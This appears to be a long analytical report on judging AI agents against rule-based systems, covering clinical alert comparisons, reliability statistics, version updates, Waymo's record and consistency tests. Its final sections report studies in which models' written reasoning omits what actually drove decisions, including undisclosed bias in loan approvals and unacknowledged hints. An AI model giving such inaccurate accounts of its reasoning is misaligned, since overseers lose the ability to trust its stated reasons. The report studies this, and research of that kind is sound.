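| Fixed rule | 2 | 148 |
| Adaptive statistical baseline | 85 | 22 |

The adaptive baseline did badly because many of these patients were always unwell. If a patient's oxygen level has been dangerously low for a month, the baseline treats another low reading as normal. Its results also show why overall accuracy is a poor measure. It chose the correct level out of four for 50.1% of readings, while a program that called every reading "not an issue" would have scored 51.8%.

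The choice between the agent and the fixed rule is harder because the agent missed 10 more cases but raised 96 fewer false alarms. If one missed case is as bad as *w* false alarms, the agent's errors are equivalent to 12*w* + 52 false alarms and the rule's to 2*w* + 148. These totals are equal when *w* is 9.6, so a clinic that thinks a missed case is worse than about ten false alarms should prefer the rule. If each false alarm takes a nurse ten minutes, the rule uses 16 more hours of nursing time than the agent and catches 10 more cases.

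The agent would fail a strict non-inferiority test on missed cases. It missed 11.5% of the cases that needed action and the rule missed 1.9%, a difference of 9.6 percentage points, which is above a margin of 5 points. Kim and colleagues don't report how many cases both systems missed, but it can only be none, one or two, because the rule missed just two. The cases that only one system missed therefore split 12 to 2, 11 to 1 or 10 to 0 in the rule's favour. If the systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 16 points, so the agent would pass only if the clinic had set a margin above 16.

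The same uncertainty affects the exchange rate of ten. If the agent truly misses 3 more cases than the rule, each extra miss would have to be as bad as about 32 false alarms before the rule became preferable. If it misses 17 more, each would have to be as bad as fewer than 6.

### Was the agent better or just less cautious?

A system can reduce its false alarms by flagging fewer patients. To see whether the agent was better at identifying which patients to flag, we need to compare the systems when they are about equally cautious. The published totals make this possible. Only two of the agent's ratings were two or more levels too low, so at least 10 of its 12 missed cases were urgent readings that it had rated "monitor".

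If the clinic had also treated the agent's "monitor" ratings as alarms, the agent would have missed at most 2 cases, like the rule. But it would have flagged 237 readings, including 133 to 135 false alarms, compared with the rule's 148. Most of its advantage in false alarms would have disappeared. On these figures, the agent was mainly accepting more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms, and was only modestly better at separating patients who needed action from those who didn't.

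However, only the agent rated any readings as emergencies. The rule marked all 24 emergencies as urgent, which counts as a success in the table above, but in a clinic that follows the labels those patients might have waited up to a day for a call. The agent rated 23 of the 24 as emergencies. It also gave that rating to 33 readings that the panel had placed lower, so staff would still have had many unnecessary urgent calls to make.

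The table also assumes that nurses respond properly to every alert. The rule correctly flagged 102 cases, but it also raised 148 false alarms. If tired nurses wrongly dismissed 10 of the 102 correct alerts, the rule would lose its advantage in missed cases, unless they dismissed some of the agent's correct alerts too. This could realistically happen, given how often hospital staff override alerts, and an offline comparison can't measure it.

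Kim and colleagues also assembled the fixed rule for the study, so no clinic had used and refined it. It marked as urgent any single systolic reading above 140 and any weight gain of more than a kilogram in a day. Staff using such a rule would probably have loosened it within weeks. A well-maintained rulebook might have raised fewer false alarms, but perhaps missed a few more cases.

### Who judged the answers and who ran the study

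AnsibleHealth built the agent and funded the study. Its founder and all six clinicians on the panel are co-authors, and the clinicians are affiliated with the company. They graded the readings without seeing any system's answers, which helps guard against bias. But they worked from prepared summaries, and their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. An independent panel that took longer might have graded some readings differently.

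When the researchers measured each clinician against the other two who had graded the same reading, the clinicians caught between 13% and 80% of emergencies and the agent caught 97.5%. The paper says that the agent also beat every clinician at catching all cases that needed action, but its table shows that one nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21 such cases, while the agent caught 19 of the same 21.

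The researchers then asked two physicians to review the 17 readings that the agent had rated at least two levels above the panel's majority. After discussion, the physicians decided that none was a clear overreaction. This result deserves less weight than the main comparison because the physicians could see the agent's full reasoning, and nobody reviewed the 38 readings that the agent had rated too low. The review also could not have lowered the agent's score.

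Regulators have long known about the problems caused by "discrepant resolution", the practice of re-examining cases where a new test disagrees with the reference standard. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives these problems special attention. Reviewing disagreements between the agent and the rulebook is different if experts review them in both directions and apply the same standard to both systems.

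The researchers ran the agent on historical data, so it didn't affect anyone's care. They froze it, as they had in the consistency test, so the results apply to one version of one agent and don't show what it would do after months of learning from nurses' corrections. In this comparison they also ran it only once on each reading, even though its answers had varied between runs, most of all for "urgent" ratings.

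### Comparisons in finance and in hospitals

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI system with the rulebook that the Singapore bank OCBC was using to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. The rulebook produced 211 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 61% of them. The AI system produced 302, and analysts confirmed 89%. Confirmed accounts therefore rose from about 129 to about 269 a month, while false alarms fell from about 82 to about 33.

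This is impressive, but it isn't a paired comparison, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many accounts the rules caught that the new system would have missed. On cases that analysts had already reviewed, the new system missed about one mule in five at its working threshold, and there is no matching figure for the rules. The reference standard is also imperfect. Police reports can arrive late, some mules may never be detected, and the analysts who confirmed the new alerts had read an explanation of why each account looked suspicious. The system also isn't an agent, because a conventional trained classifier picks the accounts and a language model only writes the explanations.

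*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested language models on money-laundering alerts. A rule-based baseline caught 78% of the suspicious cases, but only 18% of the alerts it escalated were truly suspicious. A language model without extra evidence caught 60%, and 31% of its escalations were correct. For every 100 suspicious cases, the model would miss 18 more than the rules and raise about 220 fewer false alarms, so the two break even if missing one case is as bad as raising about 12 false alarms. The remote monitoring figure was similar, although the tasks have little in common. When the model could retrieve relevant evidence, its combined score for catching cases and avoiding false alarms rose from 0.41 to 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the rules.

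Hospitals use simple early-warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse, and researchers often compare AI with these scores. According to *Predicting patient deterioration with physiological data using AI*, 76% of England's acute hospital trusts use one such score, NEWS2. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* used past records from a South Korean hospital to compare a predictive model with an older version, NEWS. The model caught 59% of cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers to intensive care in advance, and NEWS caught 38%. But these figures depend heavily on the chosen threshold. Another study found that NEWS2, at its usual threshold, caught 72% of a similar set of events and wrongly flagged 14% of the other observations.

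Of these four comparisons of AI with explicit rules, only OCBC's used the organisation's own rulebook in live operation. The South Korean study used a score that hospitals rely on, but applied it to old records. Only Kim and colleagues tested an agent that chose its own tools, and none of the four tested an agent that kept learning while in use.

Randomised trials would give stronger evidence, because chance decides which patients get which system. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of hospital monitoring and found none that compared rule-based alerts directly with alerts from a predictive model; researchers had compared each with ordinary care instead. The results were too imprecise to rank the two. The odds of death were 0.91 times those with ordinary care for rule-based alerts and 1.22 times for predictive models, but both ranges of uncertainty included large benefits and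 large harms. In a Thai trial described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a machine-learning alert increased the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour, 68.4% compared with 60.1%.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the largest recent trial of a language model in this group, randomised 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without the model. They saw 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients when clinicians had the model and 2.0% when they didn't. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial didn't show that the model helped, but it is fairly good evidence that the model didn't make treatment much worse. The model would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.2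 if the researchers had planned one.

More trials are planned, including a randomised trial of a cardiac arrest prediction system in several South Korean hospitals, which will introduce the system to groups of patients in stages (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*). Such trials are still rare. HealthDay (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness.

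## How much testing it takes to rule out rare failures

In Kim and colleagues' study, 104 readings needed action. That was enough to show that the agent missed about one in nine of them, but far too few to measure a rare failure. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 readings, a clinic that tests it on 500 readings has a 95% chance of never seeing that mistake.

### Three divided by the number of clean cases

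Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of cases, and the clinic tests it on *n* independent cases, meaning that a failure on one case doesn't make a failure on another more or less likely. The agent passes one case with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the clinic sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

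(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the clinic therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the clinic needs about 47,000 cases with no second failure. An agent has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. One whose true failure rate is 1 in 30,000 would get through 30,000 cases without a failure only 37% of the time.

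Only cases where the failure could happen count towards the 30,000. If the clinic is worried about missing patients who need action, it can count only those patients. About 22% of the graded readings in Kim and colleagues' study needed action, so at that rate the clinic would have to collect and grade about 135,000 readings. If three clinicians each took 30 seconds per reading, the grading would take about 3,400 hours in total.

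The readings also aren't independent, because many patients send one in every day. An agent that misinterprets a patient's record on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. In the extreme case, where all of a patient's readings pass or fail together, 30,000 readings from 1,000 patients count as only 1,000 cases, and the limit is 3 in 1,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives conservative limits that don't assume independence.

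### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Civil aviation uses far stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets the target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

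Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

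Testing still takes too long if programmers repair each fault as it appears. Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and measured how fast their failure rates fell as bugs were removed. If that trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed before a program met the target failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run between failures, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve the system less.

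Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, and has no other reason to trust it, should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. Anyone who wants to claim a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have more or less believed it before the test, on other evidence.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their test of over a million years would take 1.3 years. The clinic's agent partly benefits from this, since it can replay old readings faster than patients send them. But Butler and Finelli warn that someone must also determine whether each answer is right. For the clinic, that means thousands of hours of clinicians' time.

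Most organisations replacing a rule-based system don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini note that where people already make frequent mistakes, as in surgery, a moderately dependable machine may reduce the risk. They also cite UK guidelines for safety-critical software in nuclear plants, which barred designers from assuming a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed more safety had to get it from separate protective systems.

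### What a rulebook's structure adds

The argument so far assumes that nobody can look inside the software. Part of it doesn't apply to a rulebook, which people can read. The clinic's original three-line program uses only two numbers, the current and previous systolic pressures. If both are whole numbers from 0 to 300, there are 301 × 301 = 90,601 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all in seconds. The clinic then knows whether every reading below 90 reaches the urgent list, so it doesn't need a 95% limit.

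Larger rulebooks have too many combinations to test, but engineers can sometimes prove a property for all inputs from the text of the rules, such as that no reading below 90 is filed, whatever the other conditions are. Johnson and Butler stress in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind. Neither exhaustive testing nor such a proof is possible for an agent's judgements about free-text notes.

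Proofs also have limits. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain errors, and that it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. The Brigham's thyroid alert is an example of such a mismatch.

A proof also can't show how many patients a correctly working rule will miss, so a rulebook avoids the huge number of tests for verification but still needs them for validation. To show that its rulebook misses fewer than one in 10,000 patients who need action, the clinic would need the same 30,000 cases as for an agent. The rulebook would almost certainly fail, given that the fixed rule in Kim and colleagues' study missed 2 out of 104.

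### An agent that changes every week

Suppose the clinic's agent handles 5,000 readings a week and updates its memory every Sunday night using the nurses' corrections. Each version handles at most 5,000 readings. Even if experts grade them all and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, which is six times the clinic's target. The limit is about 4 in 1,000 after Monday's 700 or so readings and falls to 6 in 10,000 only on Sunday, when the clinic is about to replace the version. The clinic would have to go six weeks without updating the agent to reach one in 10,000. An agent that saved something to memory after every case would never handle two cases as the same version.

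The clinic could instead add up the whole year. If all 260,000 readings were clean, the limit on the failure rate would be about one in 87,000, but that limit applies to the average of 52 versions. If the first 51 versions were perfect and last Sunday's update produced one that fails 6 times in 10,000, the clinic would still have a 5% chance of a clean year, the same as its chance of a clean last week. Without further assumptions, the other 51 weeks add nothing to what the clinic knows about the version it is using now.

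Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate and noted that a system whose rate varies over time would need even more testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to use the same software version throughout if the results are to support a reliability claim. It says evidence from earlier versions of machine-learned components is probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what has changed.

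### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

This strict view is reasonable as a default, but a clinic can sometimes justify carrying evidence over.

One justification for relying on earlier evidence is that the change was limited. If the clinic raises its threshold from 90 to 95, its evidence about readings outside that range still holds. An agent's designers can limit some changes to the harness in a similar way, for instance by repairing a tool that the agent uses only for weight readings. But the effects of adding a sentence to the agent's memory have no such clear boundary. Littlewood and Strigini accept step-by-step improvement as evidence only when the interactions between a system's parts are simple and well understood. They also cite evidence that, in large systems that have been repaired many times, a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

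Another justification is that the new version behaves the same way on old cases. The clinic can replay 300,000 stored readings through both versions without having experts grade them. If the versions never disagree, the 3/*n* rule puts their rate of disagreement at no more than one in 100,000, so the new version's failure rate can exceed the old one's by at most that much.

In practice the result will rarely be so clear. The clinic updated the agent because it wanted some decisions to change, and an agent whose answers vary will sometimes answer the same case differently anyway. Last year's readings won't include this year's new drugs or new kinds of patient. If the agent's memory contains the old cases and their corrections, it may repeat the right answers without being able to handle similar new patients.

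A third approach is Bayesian. The clinic estimates the probability that an update is harmful, then revises it as results come in. Suppose it believes there is a 90% chance that the new version still fails once in 10,000 readings, as the old one did, and a 10% chance that the update broke something. If a broken version would fail once in 1,000 readings, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through a week of 5,000 readings without a failure. One clean week would reduce the probability that the agent is broken from 10% to about 0.1%. The same week would be much weaker evidence against a doubling of the failure rate. If a broken version would fail twice in 10,000 readings, the probability would fall only to about 6%.

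The clinic also has to justify the 90%, and might point to its record of earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini's formula says that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 50 good updates, that leaves about a 2% chance that the next one is bad, or roughly one bad update a year. This assumes the clinic knows all 50 were good, but it had only 5,000 cases on which to judge each one.

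Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, develop a cautious version of this approach, in which the old system's failure history counts as evidence that a replacement is reliable if people believe it is better. This is a form of conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

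If the clinic is willing to say only that there is a 10% chance that the failure rate is above one in 10,000, the pessimistic assumption is that a bad version's failure rate is only just above that limit. A week without failures then leaves the 10% almost unchanged. The method is more useful when the assessor has strong evidence from outside the test, such as a proof about part of the system.

An assessor can fit a trend to all the versions of a system instead of judging each one separately. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) modelled how often human drivers took over from Waymo's cars during 51 months of road tests, while the company kept updating its software. A trend can predict the next version only if the next update resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that most such models assume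 that every repair works or that the setbacks average out. One very bad update could break the trend without any warning in the earlier data.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the largest record of outcomes for a system that its makers update while it is in service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3, compared with an expected 58 or so).

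IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study from a US road-safety institute, supports the general result. It looked at about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The rate of these reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because it came from only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

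Waymo pools the miles from its software releases because splitting them by release would weaken the statistics, so its results are an average over versions, like the clinic's clean year. By the 3/*n* rule, a single version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash just to show that its rate was below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, the fleet would need three and a half weeks to drive that far, and well over a year to show directly that one version was as good as the pooled record. Waymo approves each new version by evaluating it against a set of acceptance criteria rather than relying on crash counts, and later uses the crash record to check that process.

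The record also covers only some kinds of driving. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and it doesn't report deaths separately because it has too little data. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), there was another incident involving highway patrol vehicles the next day, and a video shows a car trying to get past patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" and noting similar incidents in May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, and that this was the second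 pause that year in California.

These incidents are consistent with the safety record. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided in the construction zone, so those incidents wouldn't have changed the crash count even if it had included freeways. But they show how much a good average can leave out. Three cars also entered the same closure, a reminder that copies of one system don't fail independently. If one car mishandles a situation, every other car that meets it is likely to do the same, whereas three human drivers might have made different decisions.

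The clinic has the same problem with unusual patients. If one reading in 1,000 comes from a pregnant woman, a test of 30,000 clean readings will include about 30 from this group. The upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000 overall, but nearly one in ten for pregnant women. If the clinic has never treated a pregnant woman, the test sets no limit for this group.

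## Whether the agent decides like cases alike, and for the reasons it gives

A rulebook automatically gives two patients with the same facts the same answer, and the reason it puts on a patient's record is the reason the clinic called her. An agent with a low failure rate might not do either, so the clinic has to test for each by rerunning cases, sometimes unchanged and sometimes with one detail altered.

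### Right on average or right every time

Average accuracy is the share of single attempts that succeed. A stricter score counts a case only if the agent gets it right on all *k* repeated runs. If the runs are independent and the agent has a chance *p* of being right on each, its chance of being right on all *k* is *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026). An agent with a 90% chance on each run gets five out of five right only about 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59). *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that runs are often not independent, so testers should count the successes rather than rely on the formula.

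Running one case through the clinic's agent five times resembles normal use, even though the agent processes each reading only once. Five patients with the same facts amount to five runs of one case, as do five mornings of much the same reading from one patient.

Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of being right each time it sees a reading, while a steady agent, like a rulebook, always gives the same answer to the same reading and is right on 90 readings out of 100. Both are 90% accurate, but over five runs the erratic agent is right every time on about 59% of readings, and the steady agent on 90%. The clinic should usually prefer the steady agent, because any test that includes the 10 readings it gets wrong will reveal the errors, and someone can work out what they have in common.

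Current agents fall between the two. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks that researchers ran 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single attempts and got 47% of the tasks right all 20 times. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row on any of them, so most of its failures must have been on the same tasks each time. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, was much more erratic, solving 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time.

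*Bank-World* (2026) found a similar spread on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, while a Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and 6 on all eight.

Turning off a model's randomness does not make its decisions fully consistent. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests models on whether contracts comply with company policies, set the randomness to zero and still got different decisions from repeated calls. The unstable decisions clustered around ambiguous clauses, which is a problem because ambiguous cases are the ones an organisation buys an agent to handle.

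AI models can be inconsistent even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family.

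The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how the models would do on ordinary work. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a clinic whose agent reads numbers and notes might see a smaller drop. But the result shows that a model can be nearly perfect on single tries and still fail about one simple family in seven when it has to get every question in the family right.

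### The same case in different words

Real patients rarely repeat a case exactly, and nurses may describe the same symptom differently. One writes "nearly fainted getting out of bed" and another writes "came over faint on standing this morning". In a rewording test, the clinic changes the wording or order of the notes without changing any fact, and checks whether the decision stays the same. It has to run each version several times to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

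A rulebook that uses only numbers passes this test trivially. But it treats patients as alike whenever their numbers meet the same conditions, however different they are otherwise, and it treats two nearly identical patients differently when a cutoff falls between their readings of 89 and 90.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the most thorough rewording test so far. Priest took American consumers' complaints about financial firms and had language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, each combining the writer's age, education, social class and type of neighbourhood. The models were told to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved no action, a correction without payment, or money. Two were OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy instead of writing an answer. The main test used 1,000 complaints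 that Priest had set aside.

Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. These rates are low partly because most complaints got no money in any version. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of the versions, and its decisions on two versions of a complaint differed 3.8% of the time. A given version was the one that got the money in half of those cases, or 1.9% of the time. So if one version of a complaint won money, another would have been refused about 22% of the time (1.9 ÷ 8.6). For GPT-5-mini the figure is about 28%. At least one style changed GPT-4o-mini's decision about money in 15% of all complaints, and GPT-5-mini's in 23%.

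Some of this instability occurs even when the text stays the same. When GPT-4o-mini decided the same texts again some days later, it chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them. For Jev, however, wording clearly mattered, because a new paraphrase shifted the probabilities about four times as much as rescoring the same text did.

The rewrites might also have changed some facts. Two other AI models compared a sample of them with the originals. One flagged 3.3% of the sample for changes that could affect the remedy, and the other flagged 11.7%, but they rarely flagged the same rewrites. Excluding every rewrite that either model flagged left GPT-4o-mini's decisions 94% as unstable as before, so altered facts probably explain only a little of the result.

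Every rewording test also needs to change facts that should affect the decision, because an agent that refused every complaint would be perfectly consistent but useless. Priest made such changes. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the edited complaint described a documented bank error with a loss in dollars than when it described the customer's own mistake. The systems responded to the facts, and wording mattered mostly in borderline cases.

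Testing only for discrimination would have missed most of this. Complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or richer people did slightly better, but across the 1,000 complaints the share awarded money differed by less than half a percentage point between groups, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed most of GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps, but individual decisions stayed about as unstable. Taking a majority vote over three styles reduced disagreement about money only from 4.1% to 3.6%. Both OpenAI models are small and well behind the current best, so a newer agent may be steadier, but an organisation would have to repeat the test to find out.

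### Removing the rule

Consistency doesn't show why the agent decides as it does. To investigate that, the clinic can run a counterfactual test by changing the supposed reason, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a version for written reasoning. The tester alters the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning, and the reasoning counts as faithful if the model then behaves as that reasoning implies.

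If someone deletes line 1 of the rulebook, a reading of 86 no longer puts a patient on the urgent list unless another line also covers it. The clinic can run the same test on the agent. Suppose the agent's written instructions tell it to treat readings below 90 as urgent, and it cites that instruction when it flags a patient at 86 with no other worrying signs. If the clinic changes the number to 80 and the agent still flags her, the instruction probably didn't determine the decision.

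In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on five language models. Each model read a case and a rule from one of 20 areas, including data protection, finance and cybersecurity, and decided whether the case complied. The researchers then kept the case the same but deleted the rule, replaced it with one from a different area, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not".

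| Change to the rule | Verdicts that changed, across four general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 5% to 8% |
| Swapped for an unrelated rule | 8% to 12% |
| "Must" changed to "must not" | 6% to 14% |

With the correct rule, these four models were right 90% to 92% of the time. With no rule, their accuracy stayed within four points of that, and two of them did slightly better. High scores on an ordinary accuracy test would therefore not have shown that the four models were applying the rules, which they mostly didn't need. The fifth model, a safety filter adapted for the task, was right barely more than half the time and almost never changed its answer.

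This doesn't prove that the models ignored the rules. A decision can have two sufficient reasons. If the clinic's revised rules A and C both get a patient a call today, for example, deleting one of them changes nothing. Similarly, a model may be able to identify a violation without the rule, because the case description makes it obvious or because the model learned a well-known law in training. The researchers also cut each rule off at 300 characters, so the models were sometimes never given the part that mattered.

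To answer the objection that most cases didn't need the rule, Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where deleting it turned a right answer into a wrong one. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases out of roughly 4,000. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 100% of those verdicts, which the researchers take as evidence that models follow a rule closely when the verdict depends on it.

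That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cases were chosen for having verdicts that changed when the right rule was removed, and an unrelated rule is not much different from no rule. Only six cases met this criterion for all four models, so selection may depend more on which cases each model was unsure about than on which cases needed the rule.

Asking a model to quote the relevant clause before deciding didn't reliably help, and it made one model 2.8 points less accurate on the cases where its use of the rule was most in doubt. In a separate test using contracts, the largest model's verdicts depended more on the text, and about 32% of them changed. How much verdicts depend on the text therefore varies by task, and an organisation should measure this on its own cases. The models were fairly small and available for anyone to download, and none was an agent with tools.

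The result matters most when a rule changes. If a bank lowers the amount at which a payment needs a second check, an agent that has been deciding from general knowledge may keep applying the old amount, and its earlier accuracy score would not reveal the problem. The useful test cases are those where the new rule and common practice lead to different answers.

### Obeying a rule and explaining it

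An agent can also follow a rule but explain it badly. In *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026), five models traded shares and cryptocurrencies with pretend money for about a month in spring 2026. They had strict limits, such as a cap on how much of one asset they could hold, and some softer preferences. A program checked whether their trades obeyed the rules, and another language model graded how well their written explanations identified the rules that applied and dealt with conflicts between them. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

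| Model | Obeying the rules | Explaining them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.872 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.623 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.634 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.612 | 0.511 |

DeepSeek came second at obeying the rules and fourth at explaining them. Many of its permitted trades showed little sign that it had checked anything, and some explanations relied on wrong figures for what it owned. An auditor who read only the explanations would have underrated it, while one who looked only at the trades would have trusted decisions that were right partly by luck. Its two scores, 0.847 and 0.623, measure different things on different scales, so the gap between them has no exact meaning, but the change in ranking is informative.

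Models often broke the limit on holding too much of one asset, even though they had been given it, because they incorrectly added up their existing holdings, new orders and price movements. A rule-based system would have done this sum correctly every time, which is one reason to leave such limits to fixed code. The problem would not have shown up in profits. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 both gained about 5.7%, but DeepSeek scored 0.877 on the strict limits and GPT-5.4 scored 0.682.

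### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the nearest thing an agent has to a rule-based system's record of which rules it applied. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that the text often leaves out things that influenced the answer.

In the standard experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may leave out a hint because its reasoning was cut short, which would make its account incomplete but not false.

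The evidence from decisions like a bank's is more worrying. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They made two versions of each application that differed in one feature, and looked for features that pushed decisions in one direction but rarely appeared among the models' stated reasons. Random variation alone would push about as many decisions one way as the other.

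In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. Where the decision changed, its explanation mentioned religion only 12% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, it rejected one application on the stated ground that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other on the ground that his good credit outweighed the same debts. A reviewer who saw only one of the two files would accept its explanation.

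Jia and Mu tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer. They took solutions that the model had got right, put an error into one step, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue. With Gemma 2, a small Google model, the error led to a wrong answer in only 4% of attempts on school mathematics, 22% on general knowledge and 41% on hard reasoning problems. So the model mostly didn't depend on its written steps for easy questions, but depended on them more as questions got harder. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work with a similar conclusion, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

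If the clinic's agent behaves the same way, its arguments are least informative on routine readings, which make up most of the work. They are more informative on difficult patients, but an error in the notes is also more likely to affect the decision in those cases.

Explanations still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, reading the model's explanation helped another model predict its behavior on similar cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

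A model doesn't seem to have special insight into its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. They were no better at predicting their own. Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions either. The most reliable method was to change the prompt and run the model again.

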